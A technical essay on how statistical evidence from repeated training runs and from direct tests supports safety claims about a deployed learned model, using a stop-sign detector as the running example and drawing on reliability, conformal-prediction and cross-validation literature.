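Choi and colleagues could do 59 runs because fine-tuning takes little compute. All 59 runs of BERT-base took about seven minutes on their hardware, and 59 runs of a 14.8-billion-weight model took 2.6 hours. Almost no one can train a large model from scratch 59 times. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) mention another group that trained a 7-billion-weight language model ten times. Even if all ten runs had met a given bar, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a bad run would have been 26%.

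A team that adapts an existing model can repeat only the adaptation, as Choi and colleagues did from nine public models. The bound then covers adaptation from that starting model, which is the right claim if the starting model will stay the same. If the supplier will replace it, the study leaves out variation from pretraining, which affected stress-test results when D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times. A flaw in the shared starting model would also affect every run.

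Another substitute is a smaller model trained the same way. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five language model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They flagged a run if its final accuracy on any of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. The forty runs at the four smaller sizes produced no outliers, so a team using those models as stand-ins would have found nothing wrong. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. If size made no difference, both outliers would be among the ten largest runs only 3.7% of the time, so size probably matters, although two outliers are weak evidence.

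Coakley and Gundersen found no consistent rule that would let a team correct for model size. Smaller forecasting models had a narrower spread than larger ones in 111 of 138 comparisons, while image classifiers showed no clear pattern.

Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to use the small models to detect bad runs of larger ones early. They fitted a statistical model that sorts a small network's training into five stages, based on summary figures of its weights, and applied it to the 410-million-weight runs. With three of the four smaller sizes, the time a large run spent in each stage accounted for at least 96% of the variation in final performance. This is limited evidence that the method would predict new runs, because they fitted the relationship to the same ten runs, two of which were far below the rest. The prediction also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping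 a bad run at that point would save at most 16% of its compute.

Small stand-in models are better suited to claims about typical behaviour than to claims about rare failures. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied which kinds of text affect a language model most at each stage of training. Their main results come from a model with 1.4 billion weights, and they checked the effect of the seed on the 160- and 410-million-weight PolyPythias, with three runs per variant. The overall pattern was broadly the same. Three runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the failure probability, so a check of this size can't show that failures are rare.

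Shortening the training can also make a study overstate or understate the spread between runs, and the team can't tell which without doing the full runs. Coakley and Gundersen trained one image classifier 100 times, and the gap between the best and worst runs was 11 points after 10 epochs but 1.2 points after 200. For one of the forecasting models, the gap instead tripled between the first epoch and the tenth.

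Models from repeated runs can be used to train a final model. Kim and colleagues trained a single language model to imitate the averaged outputs of eight others, and it kept 83% of the improvement from averaging. In a safety case, the eight runs don't count as eight successes for the final model's training procedure, because the imitation step makes that a new procedure.

With one successful run, the formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 95% on the chance of a bad run, which rules out almost nothing. A team with only that run has no basis for a claim about its training process and should focus on testing the model it has.

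## What testing the deployed model can show

Testing a frozen model is the same task whether the team trained once or twenty times. The weights are fixed, so the model has one true failure rate, which is the share of frames in its intended use on which it misses the sign. This rate is unknown but doesn't change between tests.

The seed affects the deployed model's failure rate only through the weights, which are now fixed. If the team tests the model on independent frames drawn from the intended use, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution that depends only on the number of frames and the model's failure rate. The Clopper-Pearson method, which the previous section applied to failed training runs, therefore also works for missed frames. Its 95% guarantee holds for any fixed model, even one from a training procedure that fails in 30% of its runs.

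The guarantee holds only if the test frames were not used to train or choose the model. The remaining uncertainty then comes from test-sampling error and from differences between the test frames and the roads where the car will drive.

### How much 4,000 frames are worth

The carmaker's model found the sign in 3,880 of 4,000 frames, or 97.0%. If the frames are independent, the exact 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 96.5%, above the required 95%.

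Video frames are rarely independent. Suppose the 4,000 frames show 100 signs, with m = 40 frames of each, and that results on different signs are independent. Let p be the detection rate and ρ the correlation between the results on two frames of the same sign. One frame's result has variance p(1 − p). The number of detections for one sign has variance m·p(1 − p) from the single frames, plus m(m − 1)ρ·p(1 − p) because they tend to succeed or fail together. Adding up all the signs and dividing by n², where n is the total number of frames, gives the variance of the score:

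p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. At ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, so the 4,000 frames have an effective sample size of about 315.

The usual approximation of the lower bound assumes a normal distribution and subtracts 1.645 standard deviations from the score. With an effective sample of 315, the standard deviation is 0.96 points, so the bound is 95.4%, which is higher than the exact method gives.

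| Correlation between frames of one sign | Effective sample | Lower bound, bell curve | Lower bound, exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| 0.3 | 315 | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 94.2% | 92.4% |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the model passes by one method and fails by the other. The exact method is safer, because 315 frames at a 3% miss rate contain only nine or ten misses, and the bell curve is a poor approximation for such small counts. The team should choose its method before it sees the score. It can estimate ρ from how much the detection rate varies between signs.

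Filming more of each approach hardly helps, because frames from 100 signs at this correlation are equivalent to at most 100/0.3, or about 333, independent frames. The same 4,000 frames spread over 400 signs would be equivalent to about 1,080 independent frames and give a bound of about 96%.

Correlated misses are also more dangerous. The 120 missed frames could be one or two from most of the signs, and software that tracks signs from frame to frame could fill those gaps. They could also be every frame of three signs, which the car would then never detect.

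Bounds for individual conditions are much weaker. If 400 of the frames show heavy rain, they cover only ten signs and provide about as much evidence as 31 independent frames. Even with no misses, they would support a detection rate in rain of only about 91%. Supporting a rate of 95% takes 59 independent frames without a miss, the number nuclear engineers use, which is equivalent to about 19 signs seen in heavy rain.

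### Failures too rare to count

Suppose the safety case also requires that the car miss a sign completely on at most one approach in 10,000. Each test is now a whole approach, and by the formula for zero failures, supporting this rate at 95% confidence takes 29,956 independent approaches without a complete miss. A detector that only just meets the requirement would pass this test 5% of the time, and one with a tenth of that miss rate would pass 74% of the time. Even if the car saw every sign, the carmaker's 100 approaches would only support a claim that the miss rate is at most about 3%.

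Aviation sets far stricter requirements. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The limit is reasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and would still give only a crude estimate of the rate.

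Engineers have tried to get around this by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to test data from six programs and found that reaching the required reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults are harder to find and improve reliability less when removed. After 40 failures in one military-style control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

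Having several programs vote doesn't shorten the testing, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that a team would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. A carmaker that let three of its twenty models vote would have the same problem, because models from one training procedure can share many of their mistakes, as the BERT models of McCoy and colleagues did.

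Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the common reading that these arguments fix a limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which testing is useless. They had shown how much failure-free testing a claim needs at a given level of confidence, and left readers to judge whether that much testing was practical. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt now concerns the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether an answer is correct.

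For a stop-sign detector, the oracle is usually a person who labels the frames. A computer can process 30,000 approaches quickly, but someone has to film and label them. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the set contains about 30 labelling errors, while a detector that fails once in 10,000 approaches would be expected to miss about three signs. The team would have to check every apparent miss by hand, and a label that wrongly records "no sign" could hide a real miss.

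Direct testing can support moderate requirements, such as detecting a stop sign in 95% of frames, and with a lot of money perhaps a limit of one missed sign in 10,000 approaches. Stricter claims need support from other parts of the system, such as a map that records where the stop signs are.

### Carrying the uncertainty into a requirement

Safety cases often quote a test score as if it were exact. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems have tried to include the score's uncertainty using Subjective Logic, a method of calculating with uncertain beliefs. It turns r successes and s failures into three numbers that add up to 1: a belief of r/(r + s + 2), a disbelief of s/(r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2). These numbers correspond to a probability curve for the true success rate, and this curve narrows as evidence accumulates.

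Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use this logic in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* to connect measurements of a learned component to its safety requirements. They argue that engineers often don't know how a metric relates to the requirement, which target value would show that the component meets it, or how much confidence to place in the result. Their method combines opinions about the component's properties with opinions about the evidence for them.

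In a companion paper, *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) trained a network on German traffic signs and tested it on 480 images of construction signs. The network recognised 470, or 98%. To account for the sample size, they report a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1%, but for these counts that range matches a 99% interval. A 95% interval would start at about 96.2%.

They then lowered their trust in the result to account for weaknesses in the evidence. The calculation multiplies belief and disbelief by the trust in the evidence and moves the remainder to uncertainty. Allowing for errors in the model's stated confidence brought the lower end down to 94%. Allowing for gaps in the dataset lowered it more, to 91% if the data covered 99% of the specified combinations of weather, light and road surface, and to 70% if the data covered 90%.

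The adjustment for stated confidence is doubtful, because a miss counts the same in a test however confident the model was. The adjustment for coverage is in the right direction, but its size comes from the formula rather than from evidence about the missing conditions, which might be very rare or very hard. Herd and Burton say further studies need to check how well their ranges capture the real statistical uncertainty.

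*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) handles driving conditions more directly. It divides the intended use into situations, such as rain at night, and counts successes and failures separately for each. When the situation is uncertain, it splits the result between the possible situations. If rain is 80% likely, a miss adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. Its overall estimate weights the situations by how often they occur.

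They trained one detector on 70,000 driving photographs and tested it on 10,000 others. These are its results for people:

| Situation | People in the photographs | People found | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The estimates include one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 5 of 22 becomes 6 of 24, or 25%. Such starting assumptions matter when data are scarce. Changing them from pessimistic to optimistic raised the fog estimate from 21.7% to 28.3% but barely changed the clear-day estimate.

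Weighting the situations gave the same overall rate as pooling, 65.3%, but with about 21 times the variance, equivalent to testing about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The variance increased because some situations were tested on few people and because the frequency of each situation is not known exactly. Herd and colleagues conclude that the fog result justifies either more testing or a restriction on using the detector in fog. The weakness in fog is already clear, since 5 out of 22 gives a 95% upper bound of 42% if the results are independent.

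That independence is the method's weakest assumption. People in the same photograph share the same fog and light, and Herd and colleagues mention that misses may cluster in finer conditions, such as dark clothing at night. CUBICS recovered the true failure rates in a simulation with 5,000 trials across eight situations, but the simulation could not test the assumption because its trials were independent within each situation. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, and most of them would have hardly any data.

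### Conditions and behaviour outside the test

No calculation of this kind covers a condition missing from the test set. CUBICS weights only the situations its users have defined, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot account for any that nobody has encountered or imagined. If untested conditions make up a share w of the driving, the detection rate over all driving could be as low as (1 − w) times the rate in tested conditions. At the carmaker's bell-curve bound of 95.4%, the worst case falls below 95% if untested conditions make up just 0.5% of the driving. The team can narrow this gap by filming more conditions, or by restricting the system to tested conditions, provided the car can recognise when it has left them.

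Tests also measure only the behaviour that someone chose to score. All 4,000 of the carmaker's frames contain a stop sign, so they provide no evidence about how often the detector reports a stop sign that isn't there, for instance on a billboard beside a motorway. More frames of the same kind would not help. McCoy and colleagues found their models' reliance on shared words only because they suspected it and wrote sentences to expose it.

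## Whether other training runs are evidence about the deployed model

Suppose the carmaker has filmed few approaches to a stop sign in snow, and has tested its shipped detector on only fifty of them. It has also trained nineteen other detectors with the same procedure. If tests of those detectors are evidence about the shipped one, the carmaker can strengthen a weak part of its safety case with little extra work.

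1. The training procedure yields a bad model with probability at most β.
2. The deployed model is an ordinary draw from that procedure.
3. So the deployed model is good with probability at least 1 − β.

People often reason this way about manufactured goods. If at most one light bulb in a hundred from a factory is faulty, and a particular bulb came off the line like any other, a buyer can be 99% confident that it works.

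### How far the argument holds

The first premise needs a value for β and a definition of "bad". The carmaker saw one failure in twenty runs, so its 95% upper bound on β is about 22%, and the conclusion would be that the detector is good with probability at least 78%. More runs could improve that figure, but they would not define "bad". In the carmaker's study, a run is bad if it finds the sign in fewer than 95% of the 4,000 test frames. By that definition the argument is unnecessary, because the team already knows that the deployed model found the sign in 97.0% of them. The argument would be useful if "bad" meant missing too many signs on real roads, including in snow, but nobody has counted the runs that are bad in that sense.

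Sometimes the deployed model can be tested only in part. A carmaker might drive ten models through a winter in prototype cars and then train the final one in spring. The team can replay the recorded video to the new model. But if the model also brakes or steers, its driving would have led to situations that the recordings don't contain. The earlier runs then provide evidence about such situations that tests of the deployed model can't.

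The second premise fails if the team picked the deployed model because it scored best (see the next section). It also fails if anything in the procedure changed between the study and the final run. Teams have good reasons to make changes at that point, such as adding the test footage to the training data. A team can make the premise true by freezing the procedure and naming the final run's seed beforehand, so that it cannot choose among models by their scores.

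1 − β can be read as how confident someone should be that the model is good if they know only where it came from. Someone could accept both premises and still object that the weights are frozen, so the model is already either good or bad and there is no chance left for a probability to describe. The usual reply is that a coin under a cup has also landed already, yet a person who knows only that the coin is fair can reasonably be 50% confident of heads.

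I think the reply works, but it severely limits the conclusion. An assessor always knows more about the model than its origin. Once the team has tested the detector on 4,000 frames, 1 − β is no longer the right level of confidence, just as the factory's fault rate hardly matters once someone has switched the light bulb on.

### Questions about models and about procedures

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) separates questions about classifiers, which are trained models that sort inputs into classes, from questions about the learning algorithms that produce them. This matches the difference between a model claim and a process claim. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and builds it into every instrument, so it needs to know the accuracy of that classifier. A company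 whose email program learns to recognize each user's junk mail needs a learning algorithm that works well every time it runs. The stop-sign detector is like the blood-cell classifier, so its safety case needs a claim about the deployed model.

If a team has enough data for a separate test set, Dietterich advises testing a single classifier on it and computing a binomial interval. How the classifier was made doesn't matter, and he remarks that it could even come from interviewing an expert. A team with too little data for that often estimates how accurate the algorithm is when trained on random datasets of about the same size, and takes the result as the accuracy of its classifier. This is the three-step argument again, which Dietterich presents as a strategy for teams that cannot test directly.

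Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, give the distinction a modern form. Let R(f) be the expected loss of a fitted model f on new data. The risk of the algorithm A that produced it is the average

R(A) = E[R(f)],

taken over random training sets and random seeds. They prove that without assumptions about the algorithm, nobody can learn much about R(A) by running it, unless the available data are many times larger than one training set. Learning R(f) for one fitted model takes only a reasonable amount of held-out data.

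So the process claim is the harder one to support when it covers new training data. It is easier to support when it covers only new seeds, because the carmaker can train models with as many new seeds as its budget allows but can't easily film its whole dataset again.

### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation is the most common way to judge a model by testing others trained the same way. A team divides its data into, say, ten parts and trains ten models, testing each on the one part left out of its training. The team usually then trains a final model on all the data. That model has no test score of its own, so the team reports the average score of the ten.

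Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets of the same kind, not the error of the final model. The final model's true error depends only on its fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, which are the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. Coefficients and residuals are statistically independent once the inputs are fixed, so the estimate contains no information about whether the final model turned out better or worse than usual.

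Bates and colleagues illustrate this with two datasets that have the same inputs but separately drawn outcomes. Cross-validation on either dataset estimates the error of the model fitted to the first equally well. The proof covers only linear models, and the difference matters most when the number of coefficients is large relative to the amount of data. With few coefficients and plenty of data, the fitted models are so similar that one error estimate is enough for both questions.

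Other training runs can show the carmaker what is typical of the procedure, but only tests of the shipped model can show how far that model is from typical.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction attaches a guaranteed margin to a model's predictions. Instead of one distance to a sign, for example, it gives a range that contains the true distance at least 90% of the time. In the split version, the team holds back some labelled examples from training, measures the model's errors on them, and makes the range wide enough to cover about 90% of those errors.

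The usual coverage guarantee for distribution-free prediction intervals is an average over training sets as well as new inputs. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case that a 90% guarantee allows. One training set in ten could lead to intervals that never contain the truth, and the other nine to intervals that always do. A user whose model came from that one training set in ten would get 0% coverage. Bian and Barber prove that two popular methods cannot rule out this case without further assumptions. The proof relies on an algorithm constructed for the purpose, so it shows what the guarantee permits, not what usually happens.

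The split version does better. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, stated the stronger guarantee with two numbers, an error rate ε and a probability δ that the error rate for the model in hand is higher than that. If the method aims at an error rate α and the team held back n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual rate for this model is at most

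α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 held-back examples, a target of 10% and δ = 5%, the limit is 13.9%. Like the bounds from direct tests, this limit holds whatever training procedure produced the model. Vovk proves the result directly, and an appendix explains how it also follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions, which is the basis for the nuclear engineers' 59 simulations.

### A program as a random draw

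Software engineers faced this problem before neural networks were common, when they built systems in which several separately written versions of a program vote. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) treated each version as a random draw from all the programs that a population of programmers might write.

Let Q(x) be the probability that input x comes up in use. For one particular version, let v(x) be 1 if it fails on x and 0 if it does not. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible versions that fail on x. Then

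failure probability of this version = Σ Q(x) v(x)

average failure probability of all versions = Σ Q(x) θ(x).

The first is a model claim and the second is a process claim. For trained networks, θ(x) is the share of training runs that produce a network that gets x wrong. Eckhardt and Lee compare the two sums with two ways of describing hardware reliability. A buyer wants to know how reliable a particular device is, but engineers usually predict this by testing a sample of other devices of the same type.

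One reason engineers test some units of hardware to learn about the others is that testing can wear out or destroy a device, as a crash test does to a car. That reason mostly doesn't apply to software. A frozen network doesn't wear out, so the team can run it on every recorded frame they have.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that the choice of a program and the choice of an input play symmetric roles in this model. The symmetry can be seen in a table with a row for each training run, a column for each input, and a 1 wherever that run fails on that input. The average along a row is one model's miss rate, and the average down a column is θ(x), the difficulty of one input. Testing the deployed model fills in a single row, while testing twenty runs also gives useful estimates of the column averages.

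The columns also explain why models fail together. Two randomly drawn runs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate is Σ Q(x) θ(x)². Suppose half of all runs fail on each of a difficult 2% of inputs, and none fail elsewhere. The average failure rate is then 1%. If failures were independent, two runs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs, but they do so on 0.5%, fifty times as often.

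Testing many versions can also give a precise estimate of their average failure rate that doesn't apply to any single version. Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, analysed the results from Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. They estimated the average failure probability of a version at 0.00070, with a standard deviation of only 0.000006. They emphasised that this precision applies to the average of those 27 programs and not to the population of programmers. A carmaker that tests twenty models on a huge number of frames will likewise know their average very precisely, but it still needs the shipped model's own results to know how that model performs.

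### Two developers with the same weights

Two developers could ship stop-sign detectors with identical weights. One might have trained a single model, while the other trained fifty, found that ten did no better than guessing, and shipped one of the other forty. If both give the assessor the same test results, should the assessor trust the two products differently?

The argument for trusting the two detectors equally is that they behave identically. With the same weights and hardware, they give the same answer to every frame and miss the same signs, so if one is safe enough for the road, so is the other. Approving only one would be absurd, since swapping them would change nothing about how either vehicle detects signs. The ten collapsed models are not deployed in any vehicle, so their failures do not affect what either detector does.

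The case for trusting them differently is that trust depends on evidence, and the evidence differs. The assessor doesn't know the detector's true miss rate, particularly in conditions that the tests covered thinly. A training procedure that fails one time in five gives the assessor reason to suspect that it also produces subtler faults. Similarly, if ten of fifty bridges built to one design had collapsed, an engineer would examine the others closely, even if they had passed inspection.

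Both cases are partly right, and an assessor who has read both files can reconcile them. The fifty runs are evidence about what the procedure produces, so if both developers used the same procedure, the runs are evidence about both products. The assessor should then trust the two products equally, at whatever level the combined evidence supports. A reader who has seen only the first file may be more confident, but only because they haven't seen the fifty runs. Marking down only the second developer would also give every company a reason to train once and avoid finding out how much the results vary.

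How much the ten collapses should lower trust depends on what the tests can already exclude. A detector that guesses has practically no chance of scoring 97.0% on 4,000 frames, so the test score rules out a full collapse. Milder faults are harder to exclude. Suppose one run in five misses 5% of signs in snow and the others miss 1%. The probability of fifty clean tests in snow is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, for a faulty run, and 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, for a good one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the deployed model is faulty after fifty clean tests is

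(0.2 × 0.077) / (0.2 × 0.077 + 0.8 × 0.605) ≈ 3%.

The failure rate of the procedure matters here, but fifty direct tests have already reduced its effect from 20% to 3%.

The collapses matter more for what the second developer does next. For fine-tuned language models, Choi and colleagues distinguish between checking a model to decide whether to deploy it and using the failure rate to decide whether to keep the training procedure and how many runs to plan for.

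### What other runs are worth, counted in tests

The calculation above is a small example of a general method. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) separate the choice of development technique from the assessment of the finished product. They write that in a rigorous Bayesian assessment, knowledge of the process contributes to the prior distribution, which is what an assessor believes before examining the product. Detailed knowledge of the product then updates the prior.

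The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for miss rates. Beta(a, b) covers rates from 0 to 1, has mean a/(a + b), and narrows as a + b grows. If a model's miss rate comes from Beta(a, b) and the model misses s signs in n independent tests, the updated distribution is Beta(a + s, b + n − s). When the team computes an upper bound on the miss rate, the prior has the same effect as a + b − 1 earlier tests with a − 1 misses.

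Suppose the shipped model missed none of the carmaker's fifty approaches in snow. What the other runs would add to that evidence depends on their results.

| Miss rates of other runs in snow | Average miss rate | Share of runs missing over 5% | 95% bound before testing | 95% bound after 50 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (exact method) | – | – | – | 5.8% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 63% | 28% | 5.0% |
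| Beta(20, 180) | 10% | over 99% | 14% | 11% |
| Beta(2, 198) | 1% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

With Beta(1, 9), the other runs vary so much that they provide little information about this one. Updating on the 50 clean tests gives Beta(1, 59), whose 95% point is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 5.0%. This is the bound from 59 clean tests and no prior, so the other runs are equivalent to nine extra clean tests. With Beta(2, 198), they count as 199 tests with one miss, and the bound falls to 1.9%. The carmaker would need 157 clean tests of the shipped model alone to get that bound.

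The more closely other runs agree, the more weight their evidence has, whether it is good or bad. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(20, 180) both average 10%, but runs from the second lie close to 10%, so fifty clean tests hardly change the conclusion. The resulting bound of 11% is worse than if the team had known nothing about the other runs.

How much weight to give tests of other training runs, and how much to give tests of the deployed model, depends on how much the runs differ. Suppose every run has a miss rate of exactly 1%. The team then knows the deployed model's rate without testing it, and a test with no misses adds nothing. Now suppose 99% of runs never miss a sign and 1% always do. The average is again 1%, but a single test of the deployed model shows which kind it is. In practice, runs fall somewhere between these cases. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free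 prediction methods* (2023) gives a formal version of this idea for conformal prediction, showing that if small changes in the training data hardly alter the predictions (*algorithmic stability*), a guarantee that holds on average also holds for most individual training sets.

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, used this principle to improve estimates for one specific model. If x is the model's own test result, σ its test-sampling error, m the average of other models trained on different random parts of the data, and τ the standard deviation of true performance between models, their simpler estimate is

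(x/σ² + m/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²).

If σ is 1 point and τ is 0.3 points, the other models get 92% of the weight. If τ is 3 points, they get 10%. Pan and colleagues tried the approach on 300 hourly records from a bike-rental scheme, using 80 for training and 220 for testing, and measured the true error on another 17,079 records. The true error was 17,665. The model's own test was off by 2,050 on average, the average of all the models by 2,040, and a combined estimate by 1,925, an improvement of only about 6%.

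This doesn't contradict Bates and colleagues. Results from the other models show the typical performance and the spread around it, and the deployed model's own test shows where it falls within that spread.

### Where the prior comes from

The table assumes that the team knows how miss rates vary between runs, and finding that out takes data. If the carmaker learned that its other runs' miss rates follow Beta(2, 198) by testing them on recorded snow, it could test the shipped model directly on the same recordings in a few minutes. Using evidence from other runs therefore helps most where the team can't repeat the tests, as with the winter of driving in prototype cars. I doubt it is often worthwhile for a detector that only processes recorded frames.

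Test-sampling error also contributes to the differences in test results between runs. Pan and colleagues subtract this error when they estimate τ², which can make the estimate negative. One of their remedies is to set τ to zero, which makes the estimate for the deployed model equal to the average of all the models. That may be sensible for predicting bike rentals, but it would be a mistake in a safety case because it treats a failure to detect differences as proof that there are none.

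Using a Beta curve also means making a strong assumption about rare bad runs. Under Beta(2, 198), fewer than one run in 2,000 misses over 5% of signs. Twenty runs are too few to confirm this, since even if all twenty are good, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs is 14%. Suppose 14% of runs do belong to a separate group that misses 5% of signs, and the rest follow Beta(2, 198). After fifty clean tests of the deployed model, the Beta curve alone only slightly understates the 95% upper bound on the model's miss rate, giving 1.9% instead of 2.1%, but it gives a 99% bound of 2.6% instead of 5%.

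A team should also check whether the deployed model's results fit the prior. If the model missed five signs out of fifty, updating from Beta(2, 198) would give an average miss rate of 2.8%. This is a weighted average of the prior's 1% and the test's 10%, and it hides the conflict between them. A model whose miss rate was drawn from Beta(2, 198) would miss five or more signs out of fifty only about once in 700 tries. The sensible conclusion is that this model is not an ordinary draw from the prior, or that its tests were harder than those of the other runs.

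### A flaw that every run shares

Agreement among runs shows that the training procedure produces consistent behavior, but that behavior can be wrong. Suppose the carmaker's training footage contains no signs with snow stuck to the face, and every run learns to rely on the red surface. All twenty models will miss such signs. If the snow tests don't include them either, the other runs' measured miss rates may well follow Beta(2, 198), and the bound on the shipped model's miss rate after fifty tests without a miss is still 1.9%. If snow covers the face of one in ten signs seen in snowy conditions, the true miss rate is about 11%.

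Direct tests from the same footage would miss the same failures. Adding other runs is dangerous because it tightens the bound without widening what the tests cover. A defect that comes from the data shows up in every run, as McCoy and colleagues found when all 100 of their language models failed on passive sentences.

Models made in different ways provide a better check. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions that teams write with deliberately different methods, and showed that using different methods lowers the probability that several versions fail at once. In theory, such versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Twenty seeds of one procedure have no deliberate differences. If the carmaker also trains a detector on another company's footage and it finds the same signs, that is stronger evidence than agreement between two seeds,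 although both detectors could still share a gap that neither company thought of.

### Disagreement as a guide to testing

Other runs are useful even without these assumptions. If two models from the same procedure produce different outputs on a frame, the output depends on chance as well as on the data and the training rules. The deployed model's behaviour on such frames depends on its own random draw, so the team most needs to test it on those frames. This reasoning holds even if β is large or the deployed model is not an ordinary draw, such as the best of twenty runs. It implies nothing about frames on which all the runs agree.

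Comparing models also solves part of the labelling problem. Lee and Eckhardt point out that several versions allow automatic testing, because a difference between their outputs reveals an error without anyone supplying the right answer. This assumes that the versions rarely make the same mistake, but trained models often do. Even so, if two models disagree about whether a stretch of road contains a stop sign, one of them must be wrong.

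The team needs few extra runs to find most of these inputs. If a fifth of all runs get an input wrong, five runs will disagree on it with probability 1 − 0.2⁵ − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and twenty runs with probability 99%.

Suppose the carmaker has 100,000 unlabelled recordings of snowy roads and can afford to label 4,000 of them by hand. It runs all twenty models on every recording, and they disagree on 1,000. It labels all of these and finds that the shipped model is wrong on 200, which is 0.2% of the whole collection. It then labels 3,000 recordings drawn at random from the 99,000 on which the models agree. If the shipped model makes no errors on this sample, its error rate on the 99,000 is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, and its overall rate is at most about 0.3%.

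If the team had labelled 4,000 recordings at random instead, it would have expected to find about eight errors, with an upper bound on the error rate of about 0.36%. The two bounds are close, but the first method gives engineers 200 errors to study instead of eight. The team must keep the two groups separate when it computes the rate, because 200 errors in 1,000 contested recordings would otherwise look like a 20% error rate. It also needs the random sample, because only that part of the test could expose a mistake common to all twenty runs.

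## Choosing the best run, retraining, and copying one model into many products

Using results about a training procedure as evidence about one deployed model assumes that the model is a random draw from that procedure. Many developers break this assumption by training several models and shipping the one that scores best. Many also retrain every few months, which changes the model in use, and most copy one set of weights into every product they sell. All three practices affect what a safety case has to show.

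### The winner looks better than it is

Suppose the carmaker's twenty runs had all produced equally good detectors, each finding 97% of signs. Test-sampling error alone would still make their scores on 4,000 independent test frames vary, with a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points. The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would look about half a point better than it is. The overestimate would be 0.3 points with five runs and 0.7 with a hundred.

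*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) lists four things that affect this optimism: the number of candidates, the correlation between their scores, the size of the test set, and the true lead of the best candidate. Correlation helps the carmaker, which tests all twenty models on the same frames, because an unusually easy set of frames raises every score without favouring any model. By Jordan's formula for calibrated runs, the scores would then have a standard deviation of √(0.03/8,000), or 0.19 points, and the winner's excess would be 0.36 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) showed that well-known image classifiers agree with each other far more than their accuracy implies, and proved that such similarity limits the damage from reusing a test set.

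A small test set does more harm. If the 4,000 frames are equivalent to only 315 independent ones, the excess is about 1.3 points even after allowing for the shared frames. That is well over half the 2-point margin between a score of 97% and the 95% requirement.

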